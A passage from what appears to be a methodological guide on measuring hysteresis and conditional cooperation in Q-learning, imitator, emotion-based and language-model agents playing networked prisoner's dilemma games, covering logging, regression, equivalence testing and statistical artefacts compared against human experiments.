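The agents of Ku and colleagues and those of Son and colleagues that saw only their opponent's last action belong in the second row. If someone froze these agents and found no hysteresis, the result would be due to the researchers' choice of input, not to anything the agents had learned. An agent that receives its last payoff as an input usually belongs in the fourth row, because in a two-player game with four different payoffs, the payoff reveals both players' actions.

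The choice of input also affects whether cooperation develops. Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, had pairs of Q-learners play with R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + b and S = −b, so that a larger b makes defection more attractive. When each agent observed only the other's last action, cooperation never became stable. When each observed only its own, mutual cooperation was stable up to b ≈ 0.22 and depended on the starting conditions between b ≈ 0.22 and b ≈ 0.32. When one agent observed its own action and the other observed its partner's, the pair reached full cooperation about ten times faster but kept switching between cooperation and defection.

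An agent whose observations include its own actions controls which situation it faces next, so it can learn that defecting leads to a worse one. This probably helps explain why those pairs did better. But once frozen, the agents in those pairs could not respond to each other, so they would fail the test for conditional cooperation even while cooperating almost all the time.

Extra information can also reduce cooperation. Son and colleagues let agents choose their partners, and in some runs told them who their partner was. When agents saw only the partner's last action, knowing its identity cut mutual cooperation to below 30% of interactions. When they saw five or ten past actions, mutual cooperation recovered to over 50%. Their explanation is that a defector only has to learn which single partner to exploit, whereas a cooperator has to learn to retaliate against several defectors.

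The form of the information also affects what an agent can learn. Ku and colleagues gave each agent a count of its cooperating neighbours, while Weng and Lee gave each agent its own action and the separate actions of its four neighbours. An agent that sees separate actions could learn to copy only the neighbour on its left. Its curves would still rise with f, so the researcher should check its response to each neighbour before concluding that it responds to the group.

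Neighbours' payoffs are worth including if the people in the benchmark saw them. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) used networks from a human experiment and showed each language model its neighbours' choices and normalised payoffs after every round. Leaving payoffs out may not visibly change the overall level of cooperation. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, cooperation rates did not differ significantly between groups with and without this information.

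### Measuring during or after learning

Measuring an agent while it learns shows how it behaves as it adapts to its neighbours, but the curves may drift during the measurement because learning changes the agent between round 1 and round 1,000. Switching learning off before measuring shows what rule the training produced and prevents this drift, but it also removes any response that comes from learning itself.

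The aspiration learners of Ezaki and colleagues respond to their neighbours only through learning. For example, an agent might currently intend to cooperate with probability 0.5, have an aspiration level of 0.5 and a payoff sensitivity of 0.4, and play for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If it cooperates and all its neighbours do too, the probability rises to 0.88. If it cooperates and none of them do, the probability falls to 0.40. With learning switched off, the probability stays at 0.5 in both cases, so the same agent would show conditional cooperation during learning but not afterwards.

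Researchers have used very different windows:

| Study | Rounds measured | Still learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Ezaki and colleagues | The first 25 | Yes |
| Ku and colleagues | The last 10,000 of 2 million | Yes |
| Son and colleagues | The last 100 of 100,000 or 200,000 | Yes |
| Weng and Lee | 5,000 after 95,000 of training | No |

Measuring behaviour late in a run doesn't guarantee that the agents have settled. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, agents with constant learning and exploration rates kept moving between strategies, so the researchers measured the share of time spent in each. They ran every setting from ten different sets of initial values for 200 million rounds, and accepted it as stable only if those shares differed by less than 5 percentage points across the ten runs. In some settings the agents kept one strategy for so long before switching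 that even a long measurement window could have been misleading.

Many researchers avoid this by reducing exploration to zero over time, but according to the same paper, critics argue that the apparent rewards and punishments between such agents may be products of the exploration schedule.

A report should state the first and last round measured, the number of earlier training rounds, whether learning was on, the exploration rate and the number of independent runs. If learning was on, it should show separate curves for the first and second halves of the measured rounds. It should do the same for language models, because the history in their prompt grows from round to round.

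### Random exploration

Exploration makes an agent's actions differ from its intentions. Suppose an agent intends to cooperate with probability p, and a random error flips its action with probability e. It then actually cooperates with probability

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Every gap in intended cooperation is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2e in the recorded data, the same factor as for tit-for-tat and the other simple strategies. With e = 0.2, an intended gap of 0.5 appears in the data as 0.3, and dividing by 0.6 recovers the 0.5.

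This correction depends on what the stated exploration rate means, which should be checked first. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent picks an action at random with probability ε. With two actions, half of those picks match what it would have done anyway, so the flip probability is ε/2 and the factor is 1 − ε. At ε = 0.2, the gap of 0.5 would appear as 0.4.

Weng and Lee used a softmax rule, and no single correction works for it. The agent cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(−ΔQ/τ)), where ΔQ is the estimated value of cooperating minus that of defecting, and τ is a temperature that controls randomness. Suppose ΔQ is 0.1 after cooperating and −0.1 after defecting. The probability of cooperating then differs between the two cases by 0.76 at τ = 0.05 but by only 0.10 at τ = 0.5, although the agent's estimates are the same at both temperatures. Recording the estimates avoids this problem.

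None of these corrections undoes the effect of exploration on learning. Weng and Lee found that stronger exploration during training made cooperation collapse, even when they measured cooperation after learning had stopped. All 900 agents shared one neural network in that experiment, and the collapse was milder in another where ten groups each had their own network. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) reports the opposite effect for two players whose actions also change the game they play next. So it is worth training agents at two or more exploration rates before attributing a curve to the learning method.

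### How many observations are enough

Each combination of the agent's last action and a value of f is a cell, and every cell needs enough observations to estimate a probability. An agent that cooperates in 2% of 60 rounds gives about one observation after cooperation. With four neighbours, the after-cooperation curve has five points, so one observation is too few to estimate it.

For a 95% margin of error of m, a cell needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m² observations. The worst case is p = 0.5, where a margin of 0.1 requires 96 observations and a margin of 0.05 requires 384. Dividing by the frequency of the cell gives the number of rounds. The table assumes that the agent and its four neighbours each cooperate 30% of the time, independently of one another:

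| Cooperating neighbours | Rounds for 96 observations after cooperation | Rounds for 96 observations after defection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,330 | 570 |
| 1 | 780 | 330 |
| 2 | 1,210 | 520 |
| 3 | 4,230 | 1,810 |
| 4 | 39,500 | 16,900 |

A game of 60 rounds is far too short to estimate one agent's complete curves at this precision. Exploration further increases the number of observations needed. With e = 0.2, a margin of 0.1 in intended cooperation requires a margin of 0.06 in the data, which takes 267 observations per cell. Consecutive rounds also resemble each other, so 96 observations from one long spell of cooperation contain less information than 96 from separate runs.

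Simulations can usually produce enough data. Ezaki and colleagues fitted their lines to 2.5 million samples, from 100 players over 25 rounds in 1,000 simulations. But more data from the same setting may still leave some cells empty. Ku and colleagues found that neighbourhoods with four or more cooperators almost never occurred, even when agents had up to twelve neighbours. Agents that share a network, like Weng and Lee's, are also not independent, so 900 of them in one training run provide evidence about only one learned rule.

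If a cell still has too few observations, the researcher can merge adjacent values of f or leave the point out of the graph. The researcher could also fill the cell by forcing the agent's action or scripting its neighbours, but the data would then come from a different kind of experiment.

### What to log

The basic record is one row per agent per round, containing:

- the run, random seed, round and agent
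- the agent's neighbours in that round, and the action of each
- the action the agent intended, the action it took, and its probability of cooperating if available
- its payoff
- the exact input it received before choosing
- whether learning was on, and the current exploration rate or temperature
- any missing or invalid answer, and the action that replaced it.

When partners are shuffled, the researcher needs the neighbours' identities to calculate f both for the neighbours the agent has just left and for those it now faces, since an agent may respond to either. The last item matters because the computer's replacement choices in Zaragoza had strong hysteresis of their own.

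It also helps to save a copy of the agent at the start and end of the window. If a cell turns out to be empty, the researcher can then run the same agent again instead of training a new one, which might learn a different rule.

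## Calculating hysteresis and conditional cooperation

With a complete log, a researcher can group every decision after the first round by what the agent did last time and how many of its neighbours cooperated. The simplest way to estimate hysteresis and conditional cooperation is to compare the percentage of cooperative decisions across these groups. Fitting a line or a regression to the same decisions uses more of the detail. These methods can give quite different numbers for the same agent because they measure slightly different things.

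### Raw and adjusted differences

Suppose an agent has made 1,000 decisions. In the table below, "few" means fewer than half of its neighbours cooperated in the previous round, and "many" means at least half did. Each cell shows how often the agent then cooperated.

| Agent's last action | Few cooperating neighbours | Many cooperating neighbours | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 40 of 100 (0.40) | 210 of 300 (0.70) | 250 of 400 (0.625) |
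| Defected | 135 of 450 (0.30) | 45 of 150 (0.30) | 180 of 600 (0.300) |
| Either | 175 of 550 (0.318) | 255 of 450 (0.567) | 430 of 1,000 (0.430) |

The last column gives a raw hysteresis gap of 0.625 − 0.300 = 0.325. This exaggerates the effect of the agent's own last action, because the agent had many cooperating neighbours in 75% of the rounds after it cooperated, but in only 25% of the rounds after it defected.

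Comparing rounds with similar numbers of cooperating neighbours solves this problem. The gap is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 with few cooperating neighbours and 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 with many. These two situations make up 55% and 45% of decisions, so the adjusted gap is 0.55 × 0.10 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.235. This is the gap to expect if the agent met the same mix of neighbours after both actions. The other 0.09 of the raw gap came from differences in the neighbours it met.

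The adjusted gap still depends on the weights. Weighting the two situations equally, as Han and colleagues do in their measure of persistence, gives a gap of 0.25. A researcher comparing an agent with people should use the same weights for both.

The agent's response to its neighbours is 0.30 after it cooperates and zero after it defects, which is the moody pattern. The raw neighbour gap, from the bottom row, is 0.567 − 0.318, or about 0.25. Taken alone, that figure would wrongly suggest that the agent responds moderately to its neighbours whatever its own last move was.

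The adjustment accounts only for the neighbours' actions in the last round. Pooling agents with different habits can still produce a false positive, so separate checks are needed for this.

### A line through each curve

Dividing neighbours into "few" and "many" loses information when an agent has four or eight neighbours. Ezaki and colleagues avoid this by fitting a straight line to each curve. They also fit one line to all decisions together, and count a positive slope of that line as conditional cooperation. Their test for the moody pattern allows the slope after defection to be "negative or close to zero".

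A fitted line works well if the probability of cooperating changes roughly linearly with f, the fraction of neighbours who cooperated, but otherwise even the sign of the estimated hysteresis can be wrong. Suppose an agent with four neighbours has just cooperated, and cooperates again with probability 0.9 if all four neighbours did and 0.2 otherwise. After defecting, it cooperates with probability 0.1 whatever they do. The least-squares line through the five after-cooperation points is 0.06 + 0.56f. Its intercept is below 0.1, so the fitted lines suggest reverse hysteresis when no neighbour cooperates, even though the agent is actually more likely to cooperate after cooperating (0.2) than after defecting (0.1).

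That fit gives all five points equal weight. If the researcher fits the line to individual decisions instead, common situations count for more. If each neighbour independently cooperates 30% of the time, the slope drops from 0.56 to 0.08, because all four neighbours rarely cooperate at once. Researchers should therefore report how they weighted the points and show them next to the line. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compares full curves partly because its simulated points did not consistently follow a line.

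### Logistic regression

A logistic regression estimates both dependences at once and keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability of cooperating now, and let a be 1 if the agent cooperated last time and 0 if it defected. The model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁a + β₂f + β₃af.

The left side is the log-odds of cooperation. The last term, the product of the agent's own action and its neighbours' cooperation, allows the response to neighbours to differ between the two curves. For the invented agent, with f = 0 for few cooperating neighbours and f = 1 for many, the results are:

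| Coefficient | Question it answers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| β₁ | Is there hysteresis when f = 0? | 0.44 |
| β₁ + β₃ | Is there hysteresis when f = 1? | 1.69 |
| β₂ | Does the agent respond to neighbours after defecting? | 0 |
| β₂ + β₃ | Does it respond to them after cooperating? | 1.25 |
| β₃ | Does the response depend on its own last action? | 1.25 |

β₁ measures hysteresis at f = 0, although it is easy to misread as the overall amount of hysteresis. Many analysts subtract the average from a variable before fitting a regression. Subtracting the average of f here, 0.45, changes β₁ from 0.44 to 1.01. The data and predictions stay the same, but β₁ now measures hysteresis at average neighbour cooperation.

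The product term also needs careful interpretation because equal changes in log-odds are not equal changes in probability. Suppose β₃ is zero, and more cooperative neighbours raise an agent's probability of cooperating from 0.50 to 0.80 after cooperation. After defection, the same change in log-odds could raise it from 0.10 to 0.31. The slopes are 0.30 and 0.21, so the probability curves aren't parallel even though β₃ is zero. Publishing the predicted probabilities alongside the coefficients avoids this confusion.

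Horita and colleagues fitted a model with these four terms to their Hokkaido data, and used the product term to compare the students' responses after cooperating and after defecting. They also fitted a simpler model without the two terms that contain the student's own action. For the prisoner's dilemma with fixed partners, including those two terms lowered the mean squared error of the predictions from 0.22 to 0.18. It also lowered the AIC, a score that falls with better fit and rises with extra parameters, from 2,423 to 2,037. This comparison is a useful check on hysteresis because it doesn't depend on where f is centred.

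Logistic regression fails for some of the simplest agents. If an agent always cooperates in one situation and never in another, as tit-for-tat does, the best-fitting coefficients are infinite, so the table of raw proportions is the better choice.

### Jung and Hoey's agents

Jung and Hoey published enough detail to show how much these choices matter. In each of their games, 169 agents of one kind played for 60 rounds on a grid or one of two random networks, where agents averaged 5.14 and 8.48 neighbours. The three payoff tables, in the order T, R, P, S, were 3, 2, 1, 0; 1.4, 1, 0, 0; and 11, 10, 1, 0. With 17 versions of the agents, this made 153 settings. They ran 20 games in each setting, or 3,060 in total.

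Six versions were emotion-based agents that used affect control theory. Each treated all its neighbours as one opponent whose action was the average of theirs. The agents used emotional ratings of cooperation and defection, on scales such as good to bad and strong to weak. Three versions used default ratings, and the other three used ratings from a survey of human players. The three versions in each set had 0, 1 and 10 seconds to plan.

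The other 11 versions were imitators. With probability q, an imitator copies a randomly chosen neighbour. Otherwise, it copies the highest scorer among its neighbours and itself. Jung and Hoey varied q from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

An agent passed for hysteresis if it cooperated significantly more after cooperating than after defecting. It passed for conditionality if it cooperated significantly more after most of its neighbours had cooperated than after most had defected. The researchers judged significance with a G-test, which compares the observed counts O with the counts E expected if there were no relationship:

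G = 2 Σ O log(O/E).

These are some of the cooperation rates on the sparser random network with payoffs of 11, 10, 1 and 0:

| Agent | After cooperating | After defecting | Most neighbours cooperated | Most neighbours defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-based, default ratings, 0 seconds | 68.5% | 31.3% | 50.5% | 49.1% |
| Emotion-based, default ratings, 1 second | 65.0% | 29.7% | 46.4% | 45.9% |
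| Emotion-based, survey ratings, 1 second | 62.9% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 62.3% |
| Imitator, q = 50% | 56.8% | 11.2% | 72.7% | 8.2% |
| Imitator, q = 100% | 48.8% | 33.8% | 77.4% | 17.7% |

The default agents show strong hysteresis and hardly respond to their neighbours. Jung and Hoey attribute the hysteresis to the default ratings, which put cooperation and defection further apart emotionally than the survey ratings do.

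### Significance and size

The second agent in the table passed the conditionality test with a gap of half a percentage point (p = 0.049). Such a small gap could be significant because each setting produced about 199,000 decisions with a previous round (169 × 59 × 20). When that many decisions are split equally between two groups with cooperation near 50%, any gap above about 0.44 points is significant at the 5% level. Ten times as many games would lower the threshold to 0.14 points.

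The G-test statistic grows in proportion to the amount of data. For the raw hysteresis gap of the invented agent, G is 104. Multiplying all the counts by ten raises G to 1,043 but leaves the gap at 0.325.

Researchers in other fields have the same problem. White, Rassweiler and colleagues, in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, point out that a modeller can get almost any p-value by choosing the number of runs. They recommend that modellers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then report the size of the difference they find. Yoo and Ioannidis (2026), in *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, illustrate the problem with simulated medical data, in which p-values fell steadily as the sample grew from 100 to 9,000 although the true effect stayed small.

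White and colleagues also argue that testing a simulation for "no difference" is pointless because the programmer already knows there is one. This argument is less convincing for learning agents, because nobody writes the trained rule directly and an agent that never observes its own last action may really have no hysteresis. But that is a reason to estimate the gap and its uncertainty, which a p-value alone does not provide.

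Tiny differences can also make an agent fail. Jung and Hoey tested whether cooperation differed between networks in each round, since people seem to cooperate about equally on all of them. By the end of one set of games, imitators cooperated 0.00% of the time on the grid, 0.24% on the sparser random network and 0.03% on the denser one. With 3,380 decisions per network in each round, that meant zero, eight and one cooperating agents, but the difference was significant (p = 0.001) and so counted as a difference from human behaviour.

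The emotion-based agents respond only slightly to their neighbours. If an agent has five neighbours who each cooperate half the time, the average share of neighbours cooperating is about 0.69 when most cooperate and 0.31 when most defect. A 1.4 percentage point difference in the agent's cooperation rate between these situations therefore gives a slope of about 0.04.

However, people might not score much higher on this test, because it pools decisions after cooperation with decisions after defection. The Zaragoza pupils on the lattice had slopes of 0.12 after cooperating and −0.15 after defecting. According to *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, they cooperated 37% of the time on average. If their own last action was unrelated to their neighbours' behaviour, their overall slope would be 0.37 × 0.12 − 0.63 × 0.15, or about −0.05. They would then fail the conditionality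 test, although their data are part of the evidence that people are moody conditional cooperators. Jung and Hoey's agents may or may not have a similar pair of opposite slopes. Their published percentages can't settle this, because they don't divide decisions by both the agent's own last action and others' behaviour at once.

### Passing both tests

The abstract of Jung and Hoey's paper says that the emotion-based agents replicate moody conditional cooperation in "over 2/3 of the cases". The results in the body of the paper don't support this if an agent has to pass both tests in the same setting:

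| Emotion-based agents | Settings | Passed for hysteresis | Passed for conditionality | Could have passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default ratings | 27 | 100% (27) | 22% (6) | 6 |
| Survey ratings | 27 | 4% (1) | 44% (12) | At most 1 |

At most 7 of the 54 settings (13%) produced agents that passed both tests. The best version, with default ratings and no planning time, did so in 4 of its 9 settings. The version that passed the conditional cooperation test most often, in 6 of 9 settings, never passed the hysteresis test. The one hysteresis pass among the survey-rating agents may be luck, because about 2.5% of tests, or 0.7 out of 27, would be significant in the right direction even if there were no true effect.

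Agents can pass both tests and still behave very unlike people overall. The imitators passed both in every setting, usually with large gaps, but Jung and Hoey concluded that the imitators reproduced only this one of the five human patterns examined. Their cooperation typically collapsed to zero or grew to a high plateau instead of settling at a low level, as it does among people. More cooperative players earned less, as they do among people, in only 30% of settings. Only 3% of settings had the human mix of a large middle group, fewer players who mostly cooperate or mostly defect, and very few who always do the same thing.

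At least one kind of imitator should not have been classed as showing hysteresis. When q = 100%, the agent always copies a random neighbour, so its probability of cooperating is f whatever it did last, and the two curves are identical. It still cooperated 15 percentage points more often after cooperating than after defecting. Agents that have just cooperated tend to have more cooperative neighbours, which is the same distortion as in the invented example, but here there is no real hysteresis. Jung and Hoey define hysteresis with the number of cooperating neighbours held equal, but their published comparison doesn't hold it equal.

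Anyone repeating the study should also check how many neighbours each agent had on the grid. Jung and Hoey describe a "Moore" neighbourhood as four neighbours and a "von Neumann" neighbourhood as eight, but the standard names are the other way round, as in *Spatial patterns and scale freedom in a Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata*. They say they used a Moore grid, which would mean four neighbours by their description. But they also say its density was similar to that of the random network with 8.48 neighbours, so the agents probably had eight.

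### Distance from the human curves

An agent can pass both tests and still have curves that are very different from the human ones. A researcher can measure this by subtracting the human probability of cooperating from the agent's at each value of f. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* summarises these differences separately for each curve, using the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error. The mean absolute error is the average size of the differences. The root mean squared error is the square root of their average square, so it gives more weight to large differences.

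This example compares an agent with P_C(f) = 0.4 + 0.4f and P_D(f) = 0.2 to the fitted human lines from the Zaragoza lattice. With four neighbours, the agent's after-cooperation curve differs from the human line by −0.06, 0.01, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.22. The mean absolute error is 0.104 and the root mean squared error is 0.127.

Whether 0.104 is large depends on how much human samples differ from one another. The other two sets of human lines make a useful comparison:

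| Compared with the Zaragoza lattice | Mean error after cooperation | Largest difference | Mean error after defection | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented agent | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Pupils on the heterogeneous network | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Madrid conditional cooperators | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The agent's results are closer to those of the pupils on the Zaragoza lattice than the Madrid students' results are, but not as close as those of the Zaragoza pupils who played on the heterogeneous network. The heterogeneous network is the fairer standard because the Madrid lines describe only one type of player.

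The errors also depend on weighting. The agent differs most from the pupils when all four neighbours cooperate, which hardly ever happens. If each neighbour cooperates independently 30% of the time, weighting each difference by how often that number of cooperating neighbours would occur reduces the after-cooperation error from 0.104 to 0.053. The weighted error is better for judging how well the agent predicts typical behaviour, and the unweighted error is better for judging whether it follows the same rule as people.

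Statisticians have developed similar measures for continuous curves. Bastian, Dette and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing regression curves*, use the area between two curves. This area is 0.093 for the agent's after-cooperation line. Dette, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2015), in *Equivalence of regression curves*, consider the largest difference between the curves and the squared difference added up along them. They warn against comparing only summary figures, which can be the same for very different curves.

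### Showing that two curves are close enough

A non-significant difference between an agent and people doesn't show that they behave alike, since a small sample can also produce one when they differ. An equivalence test instead assumes that the difference is at least as large as some margin, and the data have to show that it is smaller.

Bin Tareaf (2026) applied this to language models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, using margins he had published before the first run. For public goods contributions, the margin was 0.10 of the endowment on either side of the human value. A model counted as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its difference from people lay within the margin. Eight of 11 models met this standard in the first round, when people contribute about 0.50, and none did in the tenth, when people contribute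 about 0.15.

The same method can define when a slope after defection is "close to zero". The invented agent with 1,000 decisions has an after-defection slope of 0, with a 90% interval from −0.07 to 0.07 if its decisions are independent. This interval lies within a margin of 0.10 on either side of zero, so with that margin the researcher can call the curve flat. With a tenth of the data, the interval would run from about −0.22 to 0.22, too wide to rule out a clearly negative or clearly positive slope. Similarly, the product term in Horita and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma wasn't significant, but that alone doesn't show that the students' two curves were parallel.

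For a whole curve, the researcher could require the interval at every value of f to lie within the margin. Dette and colleagues found a related method too strict, in that it often failed to recognise curves that really were equivalent. They instead estimate one overall distance and test it by simulation:

1. Fit both curves and calculate the distance between them.
2. If the distance is below the margin, refit the curves so that it equals the margin exactly.
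3. Simulate many data sets from the refitted curves and calculate the distance in each.
4. Declare the curves equivalent if the original distance is smaller than 95% of the simulated ones.

Their version assumes independent, normally distributed errors. Decisions to cooperate or defect are neither independent nor normally distributed, so the simulation in step 3 would have to generate whole games.

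Choosing the margin requires judgement, though human samples can help. On the figures above, with a margin of 0.05 for the mean error, the pupils on the heterogeneous network would pass and the invented agent would fail. Researchers should set the margin before anyone sees the agent's curves.

The p-values in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* don't show that a model matches people. The researchers randomly reassigned the current actions between decisions, which removes any link with the previous round, and checked whether the observed error was unusual compared with the errors in the shuffled data. Unusually small and unusually large errors both count as significant, so an error of 0.046 and one of 0.397 can both have p < 0.01.

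### Confidence intervals

All the intervals for the invented agent are calculated as if each decision were independent. In a real game, an agent's decision depends on its neighbours' decisions, which depend on its own earlier ones, so intervals calculated this way are usually too narrow.

Treating each game as the unit of analysis is safer. Jung and Hoey could have calculated the gap for each of their 20 games and then a confidence interval from those 20 gaps. If the gaps had varied between games with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% margin of error would have been 1.4 points, and an average gap of half a point would have been indistinguishable from zero.

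A cluster bootstrap does the same for more complicated measures, such as the error of a whole curve. The researcher draws games at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, recalculates the measure, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For conditions with several simulation runs, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* resampled runs first and then agents within them. Most of its conditions had only one run, so it could resample only agents, and those intervals reflect differences between agents but not variation between runs.

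Human data need the same treatment, because an equivalence test should include the uncertainty in both the agent and human results. Horita and colleagues fitted their models to 1,900 decisions at a time as if they were independent. With fixed partners, these decisions came from 25 separate groups of four. With shuffled partners, students mixed within sets of 20, which leaves only five independent sets. The Zaragoza lattice is harder to handle, since all 625 pupils played in one connected network. Resampling pupils gives an interval, but it can't show how much the curves would vary between lattices, because the experiment had only one.

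## Telling real dependence from statistical artefacts

A narrow confidence interval gives the size of a gap or slope, but not its cause. Agents that never react to their own last action can still show hysteresis in pooled data, and agents that ignore their neighbours can show conditional cooperation. Most of these false positives leave recognisable traces, and with artificial agents, researchers can also run experiments to rule them out.

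### Agents with different habits

Suppose half of a population cooperates with probability 0.9 in every round and the other half with probability 0.1, regardless of what anyone did before. The cooperative half supplies 90% of the rounds that follow an agent's own cooperation, so the pooled probability of cooperating again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. It supplies only 10% of the rounds that follow a defection, so the probability of cooperating then is 0.18. The pooled data therefore show a hysteresis gap of 0.64, even though no agent's choices depend on its earlier ones.

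The false gap grows with the differences between agents. If their fixed probabilities have mean m and variance v, the gap equals v / (m(1 − m)), which here is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64.

Economists have the same problem with employment, because people who worked last year are more likely to work this year. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two explanations. Working may change a person's later choices, which he calls true state dependence, or some people may have been more likely to work all along, in which case the dependence is spurious.

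Heckman illustrates the difference between spurious and true dependence with urns. Each person draws a ball from their own urn every period and works if it is red. If the urns hold different mixtures that never change, the dependence is spurious. If all the urns start with the same mixture but each red draw adds more red balls, the dependence is true. In Heckman's data on married women, poor controls for individual differences greatly overstated the effect of past employment on current employment, though a real effect remained among women past their childbearing years.

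A mixture of agents can even imitate the moody pattern. Suppose half the agents cooperate with probability 0.2 + 0.6f and the other half with probability 0.05, so neither type responds to its own last action. With partners shuffled every round, cooperation in a large population settles at 18%. The responsive type makes 86% of the decisions that follow cooperation but only 42% of those that follow defection. The pooled after-cooperation curve therefore rises from 0.18 to 0.70, while the after-defection curve rises only from 0.11 to 0.37. As long as both types meet the same neighbours, such a mixture can flatten the after-defection curve but cannot produce the fall seen in Madrid.

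The simplest remedy is to calculate the two curves separately for each agent, then average each curve across agents. Heckman's equivalent is a regression that gives each person their own intercept.

Individual intercepts cause a bias of their own in short runs. An agent's average includes the decisions under analysis, so if it cooperated in one round, its cooperation rate across the other rounds must be slightly below that average. For agents with no hysteresis, a linear regression with individual intercepts gives an average gap of −1/n, where n is the number of decisions with a previous round. This gap is −0.11 in a ten-round game and −0.02 in a 60-round game. The bias also shrinks estimates of real hysteresis, so a true gap of 0.5 would appear as about 0.32 in ten-round games like those of Han and colleagues.

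When agents have played too few rounds to analyse individually, the researcher can pool similar ones. Montero-Porras and colleagues first grouped their Brussels players by how often they had experienced each of the four outcomes, which gave three groups per treatment. They then subdivided these groups by how often players cooperated after each outcome. However, the first step sorts people partly by luck. Two identical agents could land in different groups because one encountered an early defection, and some real hysteresis would then look like a difference between types.

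### Behaviour that changes over time

A trend can create false dependence even when all agents are identical. Suppose everyone cooperates independently with probability 0.6 in the first half of a game and 0.2 in the second. An agent then cooperates in 50% of rounds after a given neighbour cooperated and in 33% after that neighbour defected, because most of the neighbour's cooperation happened in the first half. Conditioning on the agent's own last action gives the same two percentages, so the trend produces both false hysteresis and false conditional cooperation.

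Having more neighbours makes this worse. If all four neighbours cooperated, the round almost certainly belongs to the first half, and if none did, it probably belongs to the second. The probability of cooperating appears to rise from 0.22 at f = 0 to 0.60 at f = 1, a slope of 0.37 instead of the 0.17 found with one neighbour.

Learning agents may also drift separately. A slow learner might favour cooperation for 40 rounds and then defection for the next 40. Its last action reflects its current tendency and so helps to predict its next action, which can look like a response to the last action even if that action had no effect. Heckman also describes an urn for this case, in which a random selection of balls is swapped after each draw, whatever colour was drawn. Earlier draws still help to predict later ones, but less so as time passes.

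Comparing the gap at longer delays helps to distinguish these cases. The table shows how much more likely an agent is to cooperate now if it cooperated, and did not defect, one, two, five or ten rounds ago:

| Source of the gap | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent responds to its last action, with a gap of 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Half the agents stay at 0.9 and half at 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
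| Every agent switches between 0.9 and 0.1 with probability 2.5% per round | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

A gap that barely declines may be a statistical artefact. The researcher can also test for this by adding the agent's older actions to the regression. If only the last action matters, the older ones should not improve the prediction. Under fixed differences or drift, they do improve it, and the coefficient on the last action shrinks. However, older actions would also improve the prediction for an agent that really remembers several rounds.

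Giving each round its own intercept removes a trend that all agents share, but not individual drift. In small groups, using only round intercepts can also create a false dependence. For example, in a group of four with one constant cooperator and three constant defectors, the cooperator has no cooperating neighbours and each defector has one. Within any round, cooperation therefore falls as f rises, although no agent is responding to the others. Giving each agent its own intercept as well removes this error, so it is better to use both.

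Analysing short windows reduces the effect of both shared trends and individual drift. Grujić and colleagues compared early and late rounds of their Madrid experiment to rule out the possibility that the students had begun as conditional cooperators and ended as defectors who occasionally cooperated at random. If they had, the after-cooperation curve would have come mostly from the early rounds.

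In *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior*, Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues (2016) raised a related concern about the Hokkaido analysis. The analysis had pooled decisions from all groups and rounds, and they were unsure whether this had discarded information about how play developed.

Slow learning also makes it harder to explain a real tendency to repeat actions. The tendency may come from perseverance, which means repeating a choice whatever its outcome, or from learning more from good surprises than from bad ones. A learner with a rate of 0.2 for good surprises and 0.05 for bad ones would come to value an option at about 0.8 if it gave a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. It would therefore keep choosing that option even if another gave 0.6 every time.

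Sugawara and Katahira (2021) point out in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* that a model without perseverance can make learning look asymmetric when it is not. In simulations, they identified the true cause using a hybrid model that included both asymmetric updating and perseverance. *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task* applied the same set of models to people's choices between avatars. A hybrid model can separate only the causes it includes.

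### Neighbours that respond to the agent

When partners are fixed, an agent's past actions influence its neighbours, so the neighbours' actions partly reflect the agent's own. Suppose an agent ignores its only neighbour. It cooperates with probability 0.2, plus 0.3 if it cooperated in the last round and another 0.3 if it cooperated in the round before that. If the neighbour plays tit-for-tat, the neighbour's last action equals the agent's action two rounds ago. In a regression that controls only for the agent's own last action, the agent would therefore appear to respond to its neighbour with a slope of 0.3.

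Adding the agent's older action to the regression doesn't help here, because it is identical to the neighbour's last action. If the neighbour makes mistakes in 5% of rounds, only those rounds can show which of the two actions the agent's choice depends on, so a game of 1,000 rounds gives about 50 useful observations.

Telling real dependence from statistical artefacts is a version of the reflection problem, which Manski (1991) described in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. He asked when data on behaviour can show that a group's average behaviour influences its members. The average is made up of the members' own choices, so it moves with those choices whether or not it influences them. He showed that a researcher who doesn't know which group each person looks to cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the group has any influence.

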